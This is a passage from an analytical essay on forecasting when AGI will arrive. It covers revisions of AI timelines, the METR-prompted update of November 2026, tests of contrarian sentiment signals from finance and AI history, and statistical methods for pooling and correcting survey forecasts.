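None of these forecasts has resolved, so nobody can calculate the errors that Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression needs. The only available test is whether each revision predicts the next. Forecasters who revise too little tend to make several revisions in the same direction, while those who revise too much tend to reverse direction. The AGI rows for Kokotajlo and Lifland contain eight changes each, which gives fourteen pairs of consecutive changes, and in ten of those pairs both changes went in the same direction. That is some evidence of underreaction, but they work together, read the same evidence and share a model, so the fourteen pairs are far from independent. Some of the shifts to later dates in 2025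 would also have happened through the passing of time alone.

Even a clear result would not show whether the forecasts are accurate. A forecaster who says 2150 every year makes no revisions to fault but could be wrong by a century. Two groups could both revise their forecasts without error and still be 20 years apart because they started from different assumptions.

### The revision of November 2026

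Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates began moving earlier again in the spring. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete. Both men had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months; Kokotajlo cut his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates overall. The three said they felt somewhat more confident because three methods of estimating the date roughly agreed.

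Less than three months later they moved much further. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They called this "very unexpected". Even Kokotajlo, who had made the most aggressive of their August forecasts, had given it less than a 4 per cent chance.

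The November post is mainly about a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had put even odds on reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The post's unanimous forecast is that it "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The post also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

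In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks many of the people who revised their dates in November were correcting an earlier failure to update. The companies had been describing the acceleration for months, and he asks what anyone expected METR to find. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says that a major update on METR's report implies an earlier mistake. That is too strong as a general rule, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see things happen that she gave a 4 per cent chance. His better evidence is that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a document published six weeks earlier. People who read that document and still waited for METR before revising their dates did underreact. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now overcorrected, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027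 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating too quickly. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. One of his objections is that METR didn't rule out growth in computing power for experiments as a cause of faster progress. One model of AI research implies that if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

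Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps Anthropic's staff, who reported in informal polls that it made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 40 per cent. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher and only 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

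METR's own uncertainty partly supports his caution. It would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, close to what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year before the report came out. One method in the November post keeps only the runs of the group's old model that match the 1.7 figure, and gives a median of February 2027. This is a proper way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound. But the model had given that surprise a very low probability, and the group says it hasn't yet worked out what was wrong with the model. The simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

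Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters move their dates a lot on signs of fast progress and hardly at all on signs of slow progress, the dates will become too early and will have to be pushed later again. Kokotajlo and Lifland did push their dates later when progress in 2025 was slower than they expected, so the criticism doesn't fit their record well. It may fit people who never published a date and joined in only after METR's report.

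By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, and so whether the November forecast's move from 2029 or 2030 to 2027 was too large. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters are urging companies and governments to slow it, and if they do, the forecast can't be scored.

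## Testing whether lopsided opinion is a signal to expect the opposite

The idea that lopsided opinion signals the opposite outcome comes from the stock market, where some investors buy when most advisers expect prices to fall and sell when most expect them to rise. Applied to AI, it means expecting a slowdown when nearly everyone expects AGI soon. Economists have tested the idea on stocks for decades, and the signal is weak even there.

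### The rule among investors

In 1963 a service called Investors Intelligence began counting how many investment newsletter writers were bullish (expecting prices to rise) and how many were bearish. Its Bearish Sentiment Index is the number of bears divided by the total number of bulls and bears. According to one finance textbook, a reading above 55 per cent generally came before a rise in the market, and a reading below 15 per cent "invariably" led to a fall.

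Solt and Statman (1988), in *How Useful is the Sentiment Index?*, compared the index with the Dow Jones Industrial Average from January 1963 to September 1985. They found no relation between the index and price changes over the next 4, 26 or 52 weeks. Extreme readings were no more useful over four weeks. After the 74 readings above 55 per cent, prices rose 37 times and fell 37 times. After the 16 readings below 15 per cent, which were supposed to signal a fall, prices rose nine times.

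Over a full year, prices did move the contrarian way on average, rising 5.2 per cent after extreme pessimism and falling 1.8 per cent after extreme optimism. But those averages come from only 14 periods of extreme pessimism and three of extreme optimism, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

Trading against lopsided opinion looked good on a chart because newsletter writers follow the market. They become bullish after prices rise, so they are bullish at every peak, and prices by definition fall after a peak. But nobody knows at the time that it is a peak. Solt and Statman calculated the average sentiment reading at each year's highest and lowest prices, then used those two averages as signals to sell and buy. Of the 208 four-week forecasts this produced, 99 were right.

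Supporters of the rule also remembered its successes, such as late 1972, when 75 per cent of advisers were bullish just before a crash, and the bottom of the market in 1974, when two-thirds were bearish. Even the direction of the rule came from looking at the results. The editor of Investors Intelligence started the count hoping that the advisers would be right, and reversed the rule after a couple of years of data.

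Some later studies found more support for the idea. Fisher and Statman (2000), in *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns*, studied newsletter writers, individual investors and Wall Street strategists separately. American shares tended to do worse after each group had been bullish, although the relation for newsletter writers could have been chance. The strategists' opinions hardly moved with those of the other two groups, so there was no single crowd to bet against. Individual investors also invested more sensibly than their opinions suggested, since the share of their money they held in stocks had, if anything, a slight positive relation to later returns.

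The signal from individual investors has since faded. LeCompte, in *AAII Investor Sentiment as a Stock Market Indicator*, compares a weekly survey of them with the market's return over the following 26 weeks, from July 1987 to July 2025. The correlation was −0.22 in the first half of that period, enough to explain about 5 per cent of the variation in returns, and −0.01 in the second. (His site sells investment research, so this isn't a peer-reviewed result.)

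Baker and Wurgler's *Investor Sentiment and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns* (2006) provides the best-known evidence for reversal, but it measures what investors did rather than what they said in surveys. Its index combines six market figures, including trading volume and the number of companies going public. The effect appears mainly in certain kinds of company. In the paper's 2003 draft, which covers returns from 1963 to 2001, unprofitable companies earned 0.85 percentage points a month more than profitable ones after low sentiment, and 0.32 points less after high sentiment.

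Baker and Wurgler studied the whole market in *Investor Sentiment in the Stock Market* (2007), with data from 1966 to 2005. Shares lost an average of 0.34 per cent in the month after unusually high sentiment and gained an average of 1.18 per cent in the month after unusually low sentiment. The difference is large, but its statistical significance is modest, and they say that the timing of crashes is very hard to predict. They also defined "unusually high" by the average of the full 40 years, which an investor in 1970 couldn't have known.

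Recent work supports the effect on particular kinds of share more than the effect on the market as a whole. Li (2025), in *ECIN Replication Package for “Re-examining Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns”*, again found the effect on particular kinds of share in data from 2002 to 2023, though some of the indicators had weakened or changed direction. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, retested dozens of proposed signals for the whole market with data up to 2020. One of these, a refined version of Baker and Wurgler's index, fitted past data well, but an investor who used it to make forecasts in real time would have done worse than one who assumed the average past return.

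Kazemi (2025), in *Sentiment-Induced Misvaluation and Predictability in Financial Markets*, tested 14 measures of sentiment, eight of them from surveys. The surveys generally moved with the market but predicted later returns weakly or not at all. His own new measure, built from the wording of news and social media, accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in three-year returns between 1998 and 2022. That result is weaker than it looks, because those 25 years contain only eight non-overlapping three-year periods and he had designed the measure to pass one of his tests.

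### Why a price can come back and a forecast can't

Suppose a company's future profits justify a price of $100 a share, but enthusiasts bid it up to $150. When the profits turn out to be ordinary, the price returns to $100, and people who bought at $150 lose a third of their money because other people's enthusiasm had raised the price they paid. This can happen only if opinion moves the price away from what the company is worth and later news brings it back. Baker and Wurgler found the largest effects in young, unprofitable and fast-growing companies, whose value is hard to judge and whose shares are risky or expensive to bet against.

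AI researchers' survey answers don't affect the outcome in this way. If every respondent changes their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2045 to 2030, building it is as hard as before. The new date may be too early, but only because the respondents judged badly. Anyone who wants to bet against them because they agree needs evidence that researchers' forecasts are least accurate when agreement is highest.

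Opinion can still affect AI progress through investment. Training a more capable model usually takes more computing power (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*), which investors pay for while they are optimistic and stop paying for when they are disappointed.

Suppose some capability needs 100 times as much computing power as today's largest model uses. If investors' enthusiasm keeps computing power growing fourfold a year, AI reaches the capability in 3.3 years. If investors are lukewarm and computing power only doubles each year, it takes 6.6 years. If they are enthusiastic for two years and then lukewarm, it takes 4.6 years, which is two years sooner than if they had been lukewarm throughout. Enthusiasm would delay the capability only if the disappointment that followed were much worse. For example, if growth stopped for five years after the two good years and then resumed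 at a doubling each year, the capability would take 9.6 years.

Optimism about AI partly brings about what it predicts, which is the opposite of what happens with an overpriced share. It backfires only if a collapse in investment slows progress more than the boom sped it up. Progress also depends on more than computing power, and extra money can go into methods that fail.

Baker and Wurgler's results do apply directly to shares in many AI companies, which are young, growing fast and hard to value. An investor could reasonably expect both poor returns on AI shares and rapid progress in AI. Internet shares crashed in 2000, but internet use kept growing every year.

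### When optimism came first

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would do all human work by 1985. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". A magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

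Funding fell soon after. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for the British research council, and the government then withdrew support from AI at most universities. The American defence research agency also cut its grants. This sequence fits the contrarian reading well, but failed predictions weren't the only cause of the cuts. In 1969 Congress had told the military to fund only research with a direct military use, which would have hurt AI even if Simon and Minsky had made modest predictions.

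Their views were also not typical. Almost none of the computer scientists whom Donald Michie polled in the early 1970s expected adult-level machine intelligence within ten years. Opinion on that question was lopsided toward pessimism, so a contrarian reading the poll would have predicted human-level AI by the early 1980s and been badly wrong. The contrarian reading works for this period only if one treats quotations from two famous men as the opinion of the field.

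The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists, for example to choose the parts for a computer order. Japan's government began a ten-year project in 1982 to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and large American companies set up AI departments. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed. Companies were also finding large sets of rules expensive to maintain. The optimism had not been universal, since Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank warned in 1984 that a crash was coming. Hardly anyone was surveying researchers' timelines, so the evidence that opinion was lopsided comes from spending and press coverage.

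Self-driving cars are a smaller and more recent example. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was working to make sure that his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at sixteen. By 2020 his former project offered driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix.

It's easy to collect more failures of this kind, because a forecast that AGI will arrive by some year can be proved wrong as soon as that year ends, while a forecast that AGI is a century away can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives. Until then, every settled forecast will be one that predicted AGI too early, whatever the general mood was at the time.

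### When pessimism came first

Specialists in the board game Go still expected a long wait shortly before a computer beat the best players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top professional on equal terms, but added that he didn't like making predictions. Nick Bostrom also arrived at about a decade by extending the programs' recent rate of improvement. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016.

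Coulom's guess was reasonable for the methods he knew. DeepMind combined them with large neural networks, which improved much faster than the earlier programs had. A contrarian would have been right to say "sooner than ten years", but the rule gives no reason to prefer two years to nine. Following the rule also wouldn't have led anyone to look at neural networks, the development they needed to know about. It is hard to say how lopsided opinion about Go was, because the evidence is two cautious estimates rather than a survey.

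The low forecasts of AI test scores in the early 2020s are better evidence, because organisers recorded them in advance. But Hypermind's forecasters may have underestimated the 2022 MATH score because they had few earlier results to work from, rather than because they agreed.

Researchers also had a reason to be cautious that was unrelated to the evidence. Conitzer recalls that the AI winters, the slumps in funding after the two booms, gave the field a reputation for promising too much. At a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, the academics avoided speculating about the future, while the futurists talked about little else. If the memory of old failures kept forecasts low, then opinion did swing from too much optimism to too much caution, but this took about fifty years, which is too slow to help in judging next year's survey.

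### Counting the episodes

The table includes episodes that fit the contrarian reading and episodes that don't. The years show when people held the prevailing view.

| Years | Prevailing view | Who held it | What followed | Did the opposite happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–70 | Human-level AI within a generation | Prominent researchers | No such AI, and funding cuts | Yes |
| Mid-1970s | AI has little to offer | Funders | A boom in expert systems, but no human-level AI | Partly |
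| Early 1980s | Expert systems will transform business | Companies and governments | Collapse from 1987 | Yes |
| Around 1990 | AI has failed again | Funders and companies | Two decades of mostly gradual progress | No |
| 2014–15 | Go is about ten years away | Specialists | AlphaGo's win in 2016 | Yes |
| 2015–16 | Self-driving cars within about five years | Engineers and company heads | Limited service by 2020 | Yes |
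| 2021–22 | Slow gains on AI tests | Forecasters who entered contests | Much higher scores | Yes |
| 2023 | HLMI much sooner than researchers had thought | Surveyed researchers | Several software milestones years early | No |
| Early 2025 | AGI within a few years | Company heads and some forecasters | Slower than the boldest forecasts, then faster progress in 2026 | Yes by late 2025, no by late 2026 |

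The opposite happened in five of the seven cases without mixed results. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 23 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because people remember dramatic reversals and forget the years when most researchers expected steady progress and got it.

The episodes are also not independent. The slumps of the mid-1970s and around 1990 were each the second half of the preceding boom, and every episode from 2014 onwards depends heavily on how quickly neural networks improved. That leaves about three separate waves in seventy years: the early hopes for general AI, expert systems, and neural networks. The first two ended in disappointment, but random guessing would get both right one time in four. The third contains cases for and against expecting the opposite.

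It takes about 150 independent cases to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a rule that is right 60 per cent of the time from a coin toss. Solt and Statman had 208 forecasts from 23 years of data and found no sign that lopsided opinion predicts the opposite. The history of AI is far too short to reveal an effect of that size or to rule one out.

### What a fair test needs

In an experiment that Solt and Statman describe, a consultant claims that the market always rises when he says it will. The researchers asked 23 statisticians what they would need to see to check this claim. The right answer is both what happened after his favourable reports and what he had said before the market fell. Only five gave that answer, and the most common choice was his favourable reports alone.

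Testing the contrarian reading first requires a definition of lopsided. Investors are bullish if they expect prices to rise from today's level, but a date for AGI has no comparable neutral point. For a question about a test score, one could use the existing trend and call a panel bullish if at least 80 per cent of its members forecast a result above it, and bearish if at least 80 per cent forecast a result below it. One has to fix both the threshold and the date for checking the forecasts before anyone sees the results. The date matters because, for example, whether the enthusiasm of early 2025 looked mistaken changed between late 2025 and late 2026.

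Suppose a panel is lopsided on 40 questions, bullish on 30 and bearish on ten. The result beats the trend on 18 of the bullish questions and seven of the bearish ones. Someone who always predicted the opposite of the panel would be right on 12 bullish questions and seven bearish ones, or 19 out of 40, slightly worse than a coin flip. Reporting only the bearish questions would make this strategy look right seven times out of ten, even though results also beat the trend on most of the bullish questions.

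LEAP may eventually supply enough questions for a test like this, though many of them will depend on the same few advances in AI.

### Whether to discount the enthusiasm of 2026

The main evidence for a discount is how the boldest forecasts of 2025 turned out. Progress that year was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he and his colleagues had been "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. This is better evidence than a critic's complaint, because Altman had no obvious reason to play down his own product. Conitzer adds that some AI companies will probably soon sell shares to the public at extremely high valuations, which is a reason to expect exaggeration.

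Altman also said they had been "roughly right" about the technology, so his admission is a reason to discount forecasts of job losses more than forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

On capability, though, people with nothing to sell have recently been too cautious about what AI can do, at least in software. On hard programming problems, AI reached the level that LEAP experts had forecast for 2030 about five years early. METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research surprised even forecasters known for predicting early dates.

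Conitzer thinks it is possible to be too sceptical. He considers the danger of hacking undeniable after a series of real incidents, though companies' warnings about it may once have sounded like advertising. Before neural networks took over, he writes, AI methods repeatedly worked less well than people had hoped, but lately some have worked much better than expected. He also used a single prompt to ask an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so without help and made improvements when he asked, although the resulting model was poor. As he says, this shows that AI can carry out many of the steps, but it doesn't show that AI can invent a better method than people can.

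He now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Some tell him that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet they seem to live as they did before. Like the individual investors whose portfolios were more sensible than their opinions, they may not hold the view as firmly as they state it. That is a reason to give their statements less weight, but not to expect the opposite.

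Surveyed opinion about AGI is much less lopsided than the mood at AI companies. A contrarian who starts from the company heads, who give dates before 2030, will expect AGI later than they do, while one who starts from the LEAP experts, whose median date is 2050, will expect it sooner.

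## Turning a survey into a forecast

Neither following the consensus nor betting against it works as a general rule, so a reader has to correct a survey in stages: establish what the probability refers to, pool the answers, decide whose answers to weight more heavily, adjust for past errors, and compare the result with a trend. The adjustment for past errors matters most because it can move a date by decades, but there is little evidence for any particular adjustment.

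### Start with a probability by a fixed year

The year by which a group gives AGI a 50% chance is rarely the year that matters for a decision. Someone planning a fifteen-year research programme from 2026 needs to know the chance of AGI by 2041. Drawing straight lines between the survey's published points gives a rough figure. If those points are conditional on something, such as AGI arriving before 2100, multiplying the figure by the probability of that condition gives the overall chance.

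A respondent's answers for different years should also fit together. If an event has the same chance f of happening every year, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 63.4 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe two shortcuts that give the wrong answer. Adding the yearly chances gives 100 per cent, and averaging them gives 1 per cent. Suppose a respondent gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2035 and 12 per cent by 2050. Her answers imply a yearly chance of about 1.2 per cent until 2035 and 0.15 per cent afterwards. She may believe that AI research will either succeed soon or stall, or she may have given little thought to the extra fifteen years.

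Experienced forecasters contradict themselves too. In a survey after the XPT, about 26 per cent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38 per cent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* calls the forecasters' views inconsistent. Two extra years can hardly explain the difference, so a forecast based on either answer needs a wide margin of error.

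### Pool the answers

Suppose five researchers give AGI a 1, 5, 10, 30 and 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. Their median is 10 per cent and their mean is 25. Another option is the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds o are p / (1 − p):

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

This gives odds of about 0.16, or a probability of 14 per cent. Changing the lowest answer shows that the rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers.

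| Pooling rule | Lowest answer is 1% | Lowest answer is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 25% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14% | 6% |

The median doesn't move because the researcher who changed her answer still gives the lowest one. The mean hardly moves either, because she can lower it by at most a fifth of a percentage point. The researcher who said 80 per cent contributes 16 of its 25 points. The geometric mean counts her new answer as a hundredfold fall in the odds, which is sensible only if she has strong evidence.

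A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The researchers had to replace the zeros with 1 per cent to use the log score. Anyone who pools odds from a survey should set a similar floor.

The median is the safest choice for a survey of thousands, in which some people answer carelessly. Using it greatly improved accuracy in the XPT. The geometric mean suits a small panel of careful forecasters. A planner who fears missing an early arrival might prefer the arithmetic mean, because a confident minority can raise it a lot.

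### When to make the pooled forecast more extreme

Suppose five forecasters start at 50 per cent and each sees a different piece of evidence that justifies 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5. Their average is 60 per cent. Someone who had seen all five pieces would multiply the odds, get 1.5⁵ = 7.6, and say 88 per cent. Extremizing tries to recover this by raising the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

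extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

Here *a* would be 5. If all five forecasters had read the same article, 60 per cent would need no adjustment and *a* would be 1.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) gives this argument from missing information and another about the limits of the probability scale. A person who should say 98 per cent has far more room to err downwards than upwards, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää and colleagues, 2014) applies the power to the geometric mean of the odds and reports that this beat ordinary averages on geopolitical questions.

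Extremizing goes badly wrong when a group shares a bias. A pooled forecast of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9. Raising those odds to the power 2.5 gives 1 to 243, or 0.4 per cent. If the event then happens, extremizing has lowered the log score from −2.3 to −5.5. If it doesn't, the score has improved only from −0.11 to almost zero. Extremizing therefore improves the average log score only if events that the group puts at 10 per cent happen less than about 3 per cent of the time.

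Forecasters in the early 2020s gave low probabilities to AI test results that then occurred, so extremizing would have made their errors worse. AI researchers also read many of the same papers, so they have less private information for extremizing to recover. Without a record showing that a group is too cautious on AI questions, it's best to leave the exponent *a* at 1. For an overconfident group, it should be below 1. Raising the odds to the power of 0.7, for example, turns a forecast of 10 per cent into 18 per cent.

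Tetlock and colleagues argue that how to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they have the same information and differ because of random error, simple averaging is enough. If they have different information, more complicated methods should do better. But those methods need a starting probability, usually the rate at which such events have happened before, and there is no such rate for AGI.

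### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find knowledge that only a minority has. The organiser asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of the share of other people who will give each answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

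Suppose 100 researchers say whether AI will pass some test by 2028, and 65 say no. Those 65 know only the published results and expect 10 per cent of their colleagues to say yes. The other 35 have seen a strong unpublished result. They know that most people haven't, so they expect only 30 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 30 = 17 per cent. The share who said yes, 35 per cent, is higher than that, so the method's answer is yes, even though most of the researchers said no.

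The same numbers could arise if the 35 were enthusiasts with no inside knowledge and the others underestimated how many of them there were. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method largely on questions that already had answers some people knew, such as which city is a state's capital, whereas perhaps nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

The method can be used only if a survey asks the second question and publishes the average prediction alongside the answers. LEAP's question about how its panel would vote in 2030 is similar, but the method requires predictions of how people answer now.

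### Whose answers should count for more

The evidence for giving more weight to expertise varies by subject. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely various borders were to change. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022. Nuclear specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and everyone else 0.057 (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. There were only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997.

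For short-range questions, there is better evidence for relying on forecasters' past accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195 for ordinary forecasters'. These are presumably Brier scores, which would make the superforecasters' error a quarter smaller. But the paper also notes that tournament questions are much more tightly defined than most real problems. In the XPT, superforecasters were no more accurate than domain experts overall and were less accurate in predicting AI test results.

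Equal weights are a sensible default when few questions have resolved, because weights based on a handful of scores mostly reflect luck. Comparing the groups' forecasts first will show whether they differ enough for the choice of weights to matter. The experts' and superforecasters' medians for advanced AI were 14 years apart in the XPT, but they are only three years apart on LEAP's AGI question.

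A reader could now add an AI forecaster to the pool, since Astral Codex Ten reports that these systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But they seem to share a bias with human forecasters, because the same post says that both have underestimated AI progress every year. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that asking an AI forecaster to adopt a fast-timelines view doesn't help, because it raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the view implies.

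### Adjust for past errors

To correct a date, one can compare how long people had to wait for past milestones with how long they expected to wait:

time multiplier = actual wait / forecast wait

A multiplier below 1 means that AI reached a milestone earlier than forecast. The medians usually quoted from the XPT for the first AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad are 2030 for domain experts and 2035 for superforecasters. The organisers asked in 2022 and AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, so the multipliers are 3/8, or 0.38, and 3/13, or 0.23. The medians still need to be checked against the tournament's full results, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the probability that forecasters assigned to the actual outcome.

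LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050, 24 years after they answered in 2026. Multiplying those 24 years by 0.38 gives about nine years, which moves the date to 2035. Adjustments based on other past forecasts give very different dates.

| Past forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Multiplier | LEAP's 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rémi Coulom on Go, 2014 | 10 years | 2 years | 0.2 | 2031 |
| XPT superforecasters on Olympiad gold, 2022 | 13 years | 3 years | 0.23 | 2031 or 2032 |
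| ESPAI on the Putnam competition, 2016 | 35 years | 9 years | 0.26 | 2032 |
| XPT domain experts on Olympiad gold, 2022 | 8 years | 3 years | 0.38 | 2035 |
| ESPAI's 32 milestones taken together, 2016 | – | – | About 1 | 2050 |
| *AI 2027* on measurable progress in 2025 | – | – | 1.54 | 2063 |
| Simon and Newell on chess, 1958 | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 | 2120 |

(The value for all 32 ESPAI milestones is about 1 because making every date 1.5 times later or sooner gave a worse score. The one for *AI 2027* comes from progress at 65 per cent of the predicted pace.)

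By choosing which past questions to use, a reader can put AGI almost anywhere between 2031 and 2120. The rows at the top are also a biased sample, because those milestones are famous for AI reaching them early. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave every milestone a median wait of ten years, with the same chance of arriving each year. The forecaster's average multiplier on the milestones that arrived within three years would still be around 0.14.

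A fair multiplier has to come from a complete list of milestones, including those AI hasn't reached, and the reader should choose that list before calculating anything. The milestones should resemble the event being forecast. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so forecasts about software and mathematics are more relevant to it than forecasts about robots.

Multiplying also makes the forecast look more certain than it was. The middle half of LEAP's distribution runs from 2039 to 2065, or 26 years. Applying the 0.38 multiplier to both ends gives 2031 to 2041, only ten years. Evidence that forecasters were badly wrong should make their corrected forecast wider. One way to widen it is to take a weighted average of the probabilities produced by several multipliers.

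### How far a correction carries

Applying the 0.38 factor to AGI forecasts assumes that people who misjudged three years of progress in mathematics will misjudge 24 years of progress in every profession by the same proportion. Several lines of evidence are relevant to this assumption, but none tests it directly.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation in the XPT between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on risk by 2100. Nobody can score those views yet, so this doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over longer periods.

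The 25-year forecasts of nuclear programmes and borders suggest that specialists may keep an advantage for decades on some subjects. Error grew with the time horizon for both, but 2.5 times as fast on borders, where specialists had no advantage. The nuclear specialists also clearly beat two simple rules over 10 and 25 years: predicting no change, and giving every country the average rate of change. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that seldom change. Forecasters could also do well by distinguishing countries where change was likely from those where it wasn't, whereas AGI would be a single event without precedent.

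Old technology forecasts are hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search for studies that had checked many forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a new study, Mullins (2018), which aimed to assess at least 400 forecasts. Its results were also difficult to interpret, because many old forecasts were vague and hardly any came with a probability. For example, one from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess program, or anything else, would qualify. There was also seldom a simple baseline for judging how hard a forecast had been. Because of these problems, the record can't supply a reliable multiplier for AI forecasts.

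Experts also disagree about what the recent errors mean. Some told Astral Codex Ten that AI capabilities rise together, so the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 may be one big mistake and forecasts may do better from now on. That would put future multipliers nearer to 1. Others suspect that in AI, the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly works less well than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size. If so, forecasters who keep using the usual method will keep underestimating progress.

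Forecasters have already corrected themselves a little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A multiplier calculated from forecasts made in 2022 does not account for these small changes.

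Passing tests is also different from doing jobs. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. If he is right, a multiplier taken from tests is too low for AGI. As a possible counterexample, Epoch AI notes that the leading companies' combined annualised revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025.

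A forecaster can apply part of a correction by raising the multiplier to a power between 0 and 1, though no study shows which power is right. A power of 1 applies the full multiplier of 0.38 and moves LEAP's date from 2050 to 2035. A power of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.61 and a date of about 2041, and a power of 0 leaves the date at 2050.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that won't resolve for decades. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest paying them to predict each other's forecasts. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If forecasters expect the other group to try to answer the question accurately, their best strategy is to do the same.

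In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored against reality, and both groups did better than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. The experiment didn't include questions about events decades away, so it doesn't show how well the method works for them.

A group can also agree on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing only her own answer. If the others know that one forecaster will always do the serious work, only the answer of 500 million is stable.

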